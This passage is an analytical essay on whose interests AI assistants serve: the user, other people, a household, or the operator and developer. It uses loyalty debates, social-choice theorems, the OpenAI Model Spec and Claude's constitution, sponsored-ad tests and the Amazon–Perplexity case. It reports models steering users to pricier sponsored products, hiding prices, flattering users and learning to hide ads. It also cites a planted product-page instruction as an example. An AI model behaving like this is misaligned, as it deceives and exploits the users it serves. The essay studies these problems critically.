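Russell suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose Robbie acts whenever

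change for Harriet + w × total change for others > 0

Suppose Harriet's assistant, Robbie, gives other people's welfare a weight of w relative to hers. If Robbie jumps a queue, Harriet gains 10 units and ten other people lose 1 unit each, so Robbie does it if w is below 1. If Robbie goes to Somalia, Harriet loses 5 units and people there gain 100, so Robbie goes if w is above 0.05. No value of w makes Robbie both stay home and wait its turn in the queue.

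Separate weights for harming and helping would solve this. A commenter on Hanson's review claims that a penalty for harming others is the same as a large weight on helping them, and a reader replies that a utility function can treat losses from the status quo differently from gains. With a weight of 2 on losses that Robbie causes and 0.01 on benefits it could provide, it stays in the queue because the alternative scores 10 − 20 = −10, and it cooks dinner because the alternative scores −5 + 1 = −4. But somebody has to define the status quo. Whether moving the meeting to four takes something from the third attendee depends on whether the afternoon was already theirs or was open to whoever claimed it first.

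### Loyalty, impartiality and limits

The best case for loyalty is that assistants are like doctors and lawyers, who have a duty to put their clients first. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that an assistant could be more loyal than either, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. Users who trust it will also tell it more, which lets it help them better. Ana, for example, is more likely to mention her bad shoulder to an assistant that works only for her.

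Aguirre and colleagues also answer another of Russell's examples, in which a man has double-booked his anniversary dinner with a visit from the secretary-general, and his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They argue that a truly loyal assistant reflects its user's values and manners, so it wouldn't do something the user would be ashamed of. This works for a considerate user, but they admit that it changes nothing for an inconsiderate one. They therefore suggest a minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits, so the assistant they propose would not be loyal only to its user.

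Hanson defends loyalty by arguing that other people will have robots too, and that those robots will watch for cheating and discourage it. This is plausible for queue-jumping, which is easy to see, but less convincing when the harm is spread across so many people that nobody notices it, or when the person harmed has no assistant. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are good with technology.

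The case for impartial weighing starts from utilitarianism, the view that a moral person should seek the greatest happiness of the greatest number. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any ethical system that ranks all possible histories completely and consistently can be written as a utility function. It proposes one that combines the preferences of all humans. But an assistant loyal to its user can also have such a ranking, so this argument doesn't show that everyone should count equally.

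A better argument is that each user is also affected by millions of other people's assistants. Suppose every assistant jumps queues. Harriet gains 10 when Robbie does it, but loses 1 each of the ten times someone else's assistant does. On average nobody gains, and the effort is wasted. Everyone would do better under a common rule against jumping queues, although each user would like an exception. This is a good reason for shared limits on loyalty, but not for Robbie to leave Harriet and help people in Somalia instead.

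Developers have settled on something in between. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be helpful to the people it works with and to society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. It compares this to a person who has good values and is very good at their job. Such an assistant would ask for the time that suits Ana, but wouldn't invent a dentist's appointment to get it. If it knew about the school run, it would tell her before moving the meeting.

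Loyalty within limits is the most defensible of the three positions, because it keeps what makes an assistant worth having and rules out the conduct that would make everyone's assistant a nuisance. There is still a lot of room to argue about where the limits lie. Even the law may be too rigid a limit in an emergency. For example, Aguirre and colleagues imagine a user on the way to hospital who tells a self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit and accepts responsibility for it.

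### One assistant for a household

A shared assistant can't solve the problem by favouring its user, because it has several. Researchers call them principals, meaning the people on whose behalf it acts. Suppose Ana and her partner Tom have a home assistant that plans their Saturdays, and that their utilities are:

| | Ana | Tom | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Cinema | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
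| Stay at home | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The usual method is to maximise a weighted sum, w₁ × Ana's utility + w₂ × Tom's utility. With equal weights, the assistant plans a walk. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this method. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains that if the principals have the same beliefs about what will happen, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would make one principal better off without making another worse off. The theorem doesn't establish which weights are fair.

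Setting the weights requires comparing how strongly Ana and Tom feel, and their choices alone can't settle that, just as they couldn't for Ana and Ben. Doubling all of Tom's numbers could fit his choices just as well, but the sums would become 12, 15 and 16, and everyone would stay at home. The assistant could scale each person's numbers to add up to the same total, but that assumes Saturday matters equally to both of them, which is wrong if Tom has sprained his ankle.

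Multiplying the utilities avoids this problem. The product, named after the mathematician John Nash, favours the cinema, and doubling Tom's numbers doubles every product without changing their order. However, adding 10 to each of Ana's numbers changes the products to 20, 75 and 80, so staying at home wins. The assistant therefore needs a meaningful zero point for each person's utilities, such as what that person would get if the two failed to agree. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the two rules, notes that most AI research on combining people's values uses some version of the sum or a majority vote.

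### Reasons to misreport

If the assistant adds up whatever people report, Tom can exaggerate and say that staying at home is worth 80 to him. Russell similarly points out that people can pretend to be "utility monsters", even if none exist. These are the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary beings, whose joys and miseries are so large that a utilitarian would give them nearly everything.

Asking for rankings instead of numbers prevents that exaggeration but has problems of its own. Arrow's theorem considers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can always

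- produce a consistent group order
- follow any preference that everyone shares
- avoid giving one person all the power
- rank two options without regard to where people put a third.

The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why the mix of responses shown to raters could change the winner in pooled training. Gârbacea uses the theorem to argue that no way of combining preferences is neutral, but acknowledges that its formal conditions don't carry over directly to reward models.

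For a household assistant, a theorem by Allan Gibbard matters more. It implies that if a rule has at least three possible outcomes, leaves nothing to chance and doesn't let one person decide, then somebody will sometimes gain by voting insincerely. Suppose Ana and Tom's daughter Mia joins the vote and likes the cinema best. If all three vote sincerely, each option gets one vote and the assistant picks at random, which is worth (1 + 5 + 8)/3 = 4.67 to Tom on average. If Tom votes for the cinema instead, it wins and he gets 5, so he has a reason to hide his real favourite.

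*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the theorem also applies to an assistant that learns by watching people. In an ordinary assistance game, the human wants to teach the assistant their goal because the assistant shares it. With several humans, the assistant pursues a combination of their goals, so each person can gain by misleading it about their own.

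If an assistant sets a thermostat by averaging the temperatures people choose, they can gain by exaggerating. Ana wants 21 degrees and Tom wants 18. If Ana chooses 24 and Tom chooses 18, the average is the 21 she wants. Tom can respond by choosing 12, which brings the average down to 18. Fickinger and colleagues built a program that looks for this kind of exaggeration and tested it on a standard inverse reinforcement learning method in a small grid world. When two simulated people had overlapping preferences, acting honestly both suited the first person best and gave her the most influence over the robot. When their preferences had nothing in common, she did better by taking a route she liked less.

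If the assistant draws a name at random and does whatever that person wants, nobody gains by lying. But this method rules out any compromise that is nobody's first choice. With only Ana and Tom taking part, the draw gives her an average of 5 and him 4.5, while going to the cinema would give them 5 each.

### Making it costly to mislead

Fickinger and colleagues also study a game in which people lose some reward by misleading the assistant. They call it the bandit apprentice game, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. People take turns choosing an option, called an arm, and receive its reward, which differs from person to person. The assistant sees what they choose but not how much they enjoy it, and then chooses for the group.

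Suppose Tom, Ana and Mia each plan one Saturday, and the assistant then plans the next one by treating their choices as votes. If Tom pretends to prefer the cinema, his own Saturday is worth 5 to him instead of 8, and he gains only 0.33 on the assistant's Saturday, so he does better by choosing honestly. But if the assistant used those votes for ten Saturdays, he would gain 3.33, which is more than the 3 he gave up, so he would do better by pretending.

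Fickinger and colleagues prove that, in votes with three people, three options and random tie-breaks, anyone tempted to misrepresent their preferences when demonstrating them would also be tempted when announcing them. Demonstrating removes the temptation for one ninth of the preferences a person could have, including Tom's.

More turns make honesty safer. Let R be the value of a person's favourite option, Δ the gap between it and their next best, and T the number of turns each person gets before the assistant makes one decision. Misleading the assistant on more than half the turns costs at least TΔ/2, while the decision is worth at most R. Misleading it that often can't pay once

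T > 2R / Δ

For Tom this is 16/3, so six turns are enough. With three people taking turns, it takes 18 Saturdays to guarantee mostly honest evidence for a single decision by the assistant. That is the worst case, and Tom was honest after one turn, but the method still seems better suited to small, frequent choices than to rare, important ones.

Honesty also isn't enough to find the best option for the group. If Ana always picks the walk and Tom always stays at home, the assistant never learns how much they like the cinema. They would make the same choices even if the cinema were worth 7 to each of them, which would give it the highest sum. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with perfectly rational people, the resulting loss can keep growing in proportion to time, whereas an assistant with one such user can avoid any loss. They propose letting a person's choice go ahead only if that person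 hasn't made it before, so that everyone gradually reveals a full ranking. This limits the worst-case loss, but the limit gets weaker as the number of options grows.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs, but people who share an assistant often disagree about what will happen. Critch and Russell illustrate the consequences with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

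Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this plan in advance. The plan works like a bet on the cake's colour, and Critch and Russell prove that no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities can match it.

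They then prove what a Pareto-optimal assistant has to do. It must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it must change their priorities as evidence arrives:

priority of person i = starting weight × probability that i's beliefs gave to what the assistant has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's priority to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. If they had held the same beliefs, their priorities would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

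Critch and Russell mention family robots and office assistants as possible uses, but the result looks harsh in a home. Suppose Ana gives every Saturday an 80% chance of being dry and Tom gives it 40%. After four dry Saturdays, her priority relative to his has risen by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. Tom wants a quiet weekend just as much as before, yet his wishes now hardly count because he was too pessimistic about the weather. He would have accepted this in advance, if he had understood it, because he expected to win the bet. He may not feel bound by it now, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on people's willingness to honour them after the bets are settled.

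The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. An assistant could remove most such disagreements before they affected anyone's priority by showing Ana and Tom the same forecast.

### Assistants that negotiate with each other

Ana and her colleague have separate assistants, which have to agree on a time. Software such as Kasbah has haggled for people since the 1990s. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $9 for a CD and a buyer will pay up to $10. Any price in between benefits both. But each loyal assistant has a reason to claim a tougher limit than its user's real one, and if the seller's assistant insists on $11, there is no deal.

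The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully prevent this if the limits are private, either side can walk away and nobody subsidises the deal. In a standard example, each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20. The best procedure then misses every deal in which the buyer's limit is less than $5 above the seller's, though it captures 84% of the possible gains. The result holds however clever the assistants are, because it follows from their incentives.

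A shared rule against lying could help both users. If neither assistant may misstate its user's limit, they can find every worthwhile deal, unless users give their own assistants false limits. The rule would also help with scheduling, because two assistants that both invent appointments may find no shared free time. Aguirre and colleagues expect loyal assistants to cooperate in other ways too, much as spam filters pool reports from many users.

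These results describe ideal bargainers, so they don't show how well a language model bargains, or whether it would keep Ana's limit secret if the other assistant kept asking. Users with weaker assistants could also get consistently worse deals.

### Bounds on personalisation

Rules of this kind have to apply even when users would prefer an exception. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which governments set limits for every assistant, providers add their own, and users adjust whatever remains. If a manager asks how to avoid hiring women, discrimination law applies regardless of what the manager wants. The provider decides whether the assistant should also challenge the stereotype behind the request, and the manager can choose how long the answer is.

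Kirk and colleagues list harms to society that a user might never notice, including polarisation and the use of personalised text for fraud or political persuasion. They also list benefits, such as better service for people whose dialects current models handle badly. Some of the harms arise because a system personalises too well. If Ana's assistant fits every answer to her existing opinions and her neighbour's does the same for him, both may be pleased, but they will have less in common to talk about. The list draws heavily on research into older technologies such as social media, and they call it a first version, so it is more useful for identifying risks than for judging their size.

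The three tiers also don't specify what the limits should be. Developers could try to compute the limits from everybody's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is intractable and would encourage people to misreport their preferences. They propose that people instead negotiate standards for the assistant's role, which requires some way of consulting those people.

### What public consultations have found

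In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or write their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Later consultations have mostly asked people to judge examples.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI also had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested and deferred or rejected others.

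The 80% agreement is weaker support for the document than it seems. The model that applied the rules had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. Participants also had to read English, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether its final changes reflected what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For the manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, they gave a negative average rating to the criterion of helping as long as the advice stayed within the law. The highest-rated criteria that were compatible with one another included warning about legal penalties and challenging the stereotype. So these participants wanted limits stricter than the law, at least in this case, although only about 17 people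 on average contributed to each prompt.

The criteria often conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. To test how well the criteria explained people's preferences, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies. The reply that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, but the scores matched about 75% of the crowd's overall ordering. Shared criteria therefore describe a group's preferences better than an individual's. The new replies were all versions of one popular answer, which probably made individual preferences harder to predict.

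Consultations have also begun to cover assistants that act for people. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how such assistants should be used, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Meta and Stanford University ran the forum with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports a finding closer to Russell's dilemma. Only 28% of participants in its international surveys thought an AI system should go against rules or authorities when it concludes that this would lead to a better result. Yet 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. Many people seem willing to trust an AI system's judgement without wanting it to break rules for the greater good.

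In a much larger survey, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, but this finding doesn't help a developer decide what an assistant should do when its user's request harms a colleague.

OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged individual replies without necessarily considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. People who judge a reply from the user's point of view may also overlook the people it disadvantages. A consultation could correct for this by asking each participant to judge the same request twice, once as Ana, who wants the meeting at four, and once as the colleague who has to collect his son.

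## When the user's wishes conflict with the company's

The company behind an assistant may also want something its user doesn't. Suppose Ana needs a kettle and asks the assistant on a shop's website, which may run on the same language model as ChatGPT or Claude. The model gets instructions from the company that built it, from the shop and from Ana. Anthropic uses the term "operator" for a business like the shop, which puts a developer's model into its own product and instructs it there. Customers usually can't see those instructions. If the shop earns more from one kettle than another, the assistant needs a rule about whose instructions come first.

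### Two orders of authority

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict:

1. root rules, which nobody can override, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons
2. system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change
3. instructions from the operator, whom OpenAI calls the developer
4. instructions from the user
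5. guidelines, such as a default tone, which give way even to hints about what the user wants.

Web pages and files have no authority by default, so if a product page contains the words "tell shoppers to buy this kettle", the model should treat them as information. OpenAI placed root rules above system rules in September 2025. Its summary of the latest update, dated 18 August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes*, doesn't mention any change to that order.

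Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a similar order. Its chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the most authority because it created and trains Claude, generally followed by operators and then users. Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer, and follow an odd-looking instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. Users can adjust Claude's behaviour within the limits the operator allows.

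However, Anthropic doesn't apply this order strictly, because users keep some protections that no operator can remove. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. It shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their interests (for example, by inventing a deadline), or help an operator act illegally against them.

OpenAI's root and system rules also protect users. An operator can't override the rules on privacy or have the model break the law. But truthfulness and objectivity rank lower. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as user-level defaults that only explicit instructions can override, and the Model Spec lets operators as well as users override defaults at that level. The written rules therefore give an operator more freedom to make OpenAI's model mislead a customer than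 to make Claude do so. In practice the difference may be smaller, because OpenAI has separate usage policies for businesses that build on its models.

### A customer who asks for the cheapest kettle

Suppose the shop sells one kettle for $20 and another for $45, and it tells its assistant to promote the second. Ana asks for the cheapest. What the assistant should do depends on exactly what the shop told it:

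| The shop's instruction | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the $45 kettle too | Answer Ana, then mention it | Answer Ana, then mention it |
| Don't discuss other shops | Follow the instruction | Follow it, but tell Ana what it can't discuss |
| Keep the $20 kettle secret | Probably decline to name the cheapest, without lying | Probably tell Ana it can't help her find the cheapest |
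| Say that the $45 kettle is the cheapest | Refuse, because the claim is illegal in many countries | Refuse, because it would deceive her |

OpenAI discusses a case very similar to the one in the second row. An assistant for a fictional shop called Acme has instructions not to mention other shops. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, OpenAI says the assistant should decline and offer to describe Acme's similar products.

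The third row is less certain. In another of OpenAI's examples, a customer-service assistant has confidential instructions about refunds. It should decline to reveal them but still tell the customer that it isn't authorised to give refunds. OpenAI says that a model should refuse rather than lie, with rare exceptions. By analogy, the shop's assistant could decline to name the cheapest kettle, which would at least give Ana reason to be suspicious, but it couldn't name the wrong one.

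The two companies reach the same answer in the fourth row for different reasons. Claude should refuse to tell the lie whether or not it is legal. OpenAI's rule about obeying the law outranks the shop's instructions, but if the lie were legal, Ana would have to rely on the truthfulness default, which the shop can override, and on OpenAI's general commitment not to let anyone use its models for manipulation.

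OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers. If a user with little money asks about upgrading from ChatGPT's free plan, the model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. But the rule doesn't cover shops, so the model may still push Ana towards a more expensive kettle if a shop instructs it to.

Ana has more protection if the assistant is buying the kettle for her. OpenAI has a root rule that an assistant must stay within an agreed scope, including how much it may spend. If she has set a limit of $25, the assistant can't order the $45 kettle without asking her, even if it thinks she would be better off with that one.

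### Why companies rank above users

Companies can be legally responsible for what their assistants say. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. A business that has to pay for its assistant's promises has good reason to limit what the assistant can promise. In one of OpenAI's examples, a car dealer's assistant should ignore a customer's order to sell a car for $1.

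Safety is another reason, since a limit wouldn't protect anyone if any user could remove it by asking. Some products also work only if users can't override their instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor told to offer hints. If a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should offer another hint.

One objection is that the assistant then doesn't serve the user. OpenAI replies that it trusts the market, because operators who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This works for restrictions that users notice, such as a recipe assistant refusing to discuss football. But Ana may never find out that a shop's assistant steered her away from a $20 kettle.

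A better defense of a shop's assistant is that it resembles a salesperson, and most people know that salespeople work for the shop. But this doesn't excuse the assistant that reads Ana's email and has information about her bad shoulder, because she reasonably thinks of that assistant as hers. ChatGPT and Claude's own app usually have no separate operator, so any conflict is between Ana and the company that made the assistant.

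In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. This is too strong. Anthropic's instructions do come first, and Claude should weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic. But under the constitution, Claude should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. Shany is more convincing about Anthropic's more specific guidelines, on subjects such as medical advice, which the constitution explains only briefly. Anthropic wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution. So even a user who has read the whole constitution can't be sure which rules apply to her.

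OpenAI makes stronger promises about ChatGPT than about other companies' products. It says it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit the user. These promises are about intentions, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users although nobody had intended it to.

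### Advertising and the use of conversations

Advertising makes such promises harder to keep. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising* that it planned to test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. It promised never to sell users' data or conversations to advertisers. That stops a physiotherapy clinic from reading Ana's messages. But if the clinic's ad appears only in conversations about shoulder pain and Ana clicks on it, the clinic can still guess what she was discussing.

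On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. The policy didn't initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

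A labelled ad below an answer is much less worrying than a payment that changes the answer. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might one day slant its answer about a political issue towards a party that had paid the company. The essay cites a 2023 analysis of 121 randomised trials, which found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. It also cites a later analysis of eight studies, which found no significant difference between AI models and people. Both analyses may understate how persuasive the latest models are.

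A user would find it hard to detect such a payment from a single answer. Suppose an assistant scores each product by

score = value to the user + λ × payment to the company

where λ (lambda) is how much the assistant cares about the payment. If the $20 kettle is worth 3 to Ana and pays nothing, and the $45 one is worth 2 and pays 4, the assistant recommends the costlier kettle whenever λ is above 0.25. Ana sees only a recommendation for a decent kettle, with sensible reasons.

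Researchers can detect the payment's effect by asking the assistant the same question many times, with and without a sponsor. If a product's share of recommendations rises from 50% to 73% when it gains a sponsor, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the sponsorship affects the assistant's choice as much as one extra unit of value to the user would.

### Tests with sponsored products

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in situations where a company's advertising income conflicted with the user's welfare. Most of the models put the company first in at least some of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 disrupted purchases by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time. Some models also concealed prices.

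These figures are for individual models in particular tests, so they don't show how often assistants in general favour a sponsor. OpenAI had also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, before the paper came out. The developers' own rules allow some of this behaviour, since an operator may ask a model to mention a sponsored product, but hiding a price from someone who is trying to compare products is much harder to defend.

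A month later, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the paper's four experiments on twelve models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's message removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. This suggests the models could compare the products fairly and did so when the user made clear she wanted a comparison. The repeat also ran into three hidden implementation errors that the original paper's description didn't rule out, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact percentages.

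The remedy didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, which *Just Ask for a Table* treats as the case that matters most for policy. It also protects only people who know about it, so if one customer in ten asks for a table, the shop can still steer the other nine.

People may not realise that they need protection. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, and they rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly than replies without ads. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. An assistant trained on users' ratings could therefore learn to hide ads in its replies, much as the models in the booking experiment learned to hide errors.

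### Taking a learned profile to a rival

If Ana suspects that her assistant favours advertisers, she can switch to another one. But the new assistant will start without her preferences, such as seeing emails before they go out, and she will have to correct its mistakes again. Suppose she would lose 26 units of value in total to those mistakes, and she expects to use an assistant for another 52 weeks. She can then lose up to 26/52 = 0.5 units a week to her present assistant's biased recommendations before switching is worthwhile. If she could take enough of her profile along to halve the loss from switching, that limit would fall to 0.25, so portable profiles help even the users who stay.

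How much Ana can take to another assistant depends on how her current one stores what it has learned. She can copy written instructions and memories, but not a learned embedding.

If Ana lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally entitles her to receive, in machine-readable form, the data she has provided to a company and to pass it to another. European regulators interpret this to include records of how she used the service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. So she can take the message in which she objected to an unapproved email, but has no right under this rule to transfer the inference "wants to approve emails". A rival could draw its own conclusions from her old conversations, which may make this limit less important. But she would have to trust the rival with all of those conversations, when a list of twenty rules might have been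 enough.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would rather deal with the conflict of interest directly. In 2016, Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect people's data should owe them duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers, and called such companies information fiduciaries. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. Aguirre and colleagues, who defend loyal assistants, apply the same idea to AI.

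Under such a duty, Ana's own assistant couldn't recommend the $45 kettle in order to earn the assistant's maker a commission. Disclosing the commission in a small label might not be enough, since a lawyer with a conflict of interest usually needs the client's informed consent and sometimes has to turn down the work.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019, arguing that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't also be loyal to the people it targets. They also worried that the idea would distract from stronger measures, such as limiting the power of the largest companies. Supporters can answer that investment managers also have shareholders, yet must put their clients' interests first when they give advice. But this answer works only if the law forces companies to give up profitable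 conflicts of interest, and a weak duty might just make them look trustworthy.

It is also hard to decide what loyalty requires. If the duty is to serve Ana's best interests, a court or a company has to decide what those are, which brings back the problem of paternalism. If the duty is to do whatever she says, the assistant can harm other people. A duty of loyalty for all assistants would also make little sense for one run by a shop, whose job is to sell the shop's goods.

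I think a narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. A company that offers an assistant as the user's own would be forbidden to let payments influence the assistant's recommendations, or to use what it has learned about the user against her. A shop's assistant would only have to make clear whom it works for. Enforcing this wouldn't require deciding what is good for Ana, because an investigator could run the same requests with and without a sponsor and compare the results.

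The main rules now in force forbid certain kinds of deception but don't require loyalty. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Overpaying by $25 for a kettle is probably not significant harm. EU consumer law also requires traders to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results, which may well apply to an assistant that ranks products. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An assistant would risk breaking these consumer rules if it lied about the price, but perhaps not if it truthfully praised the more expensive kettle and let Ana draw the wrong conclusion.

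### Amazon against Perplexity

A user's assistant can also come into conflict with a company whose site it visits for her. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, accusing it of secretly accessing customers' accounts and creating security risks. Amazon also said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to block agents because they don't look at its ads.

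In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon's site. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which required it to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, reasoning that Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the user was the one accessing the site. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

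MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary ban and whether Amazon was likely to win under the federal act and a similar California law. Amazon could still ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the lawsuit continues in San Francisco.

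If courts keep to this reasoning, shops will find it harder to insist that Ana use their assistant instead of her own. The same reasoning could make her responsible for more of what her assistant does, since the law would treat its visits as hers. It also places no duty on Perplexity to serve her well, so an assistant with the right to enter Amazon's site on Ana's behalf could still choose the kettle whose maker had paid Perplexity.
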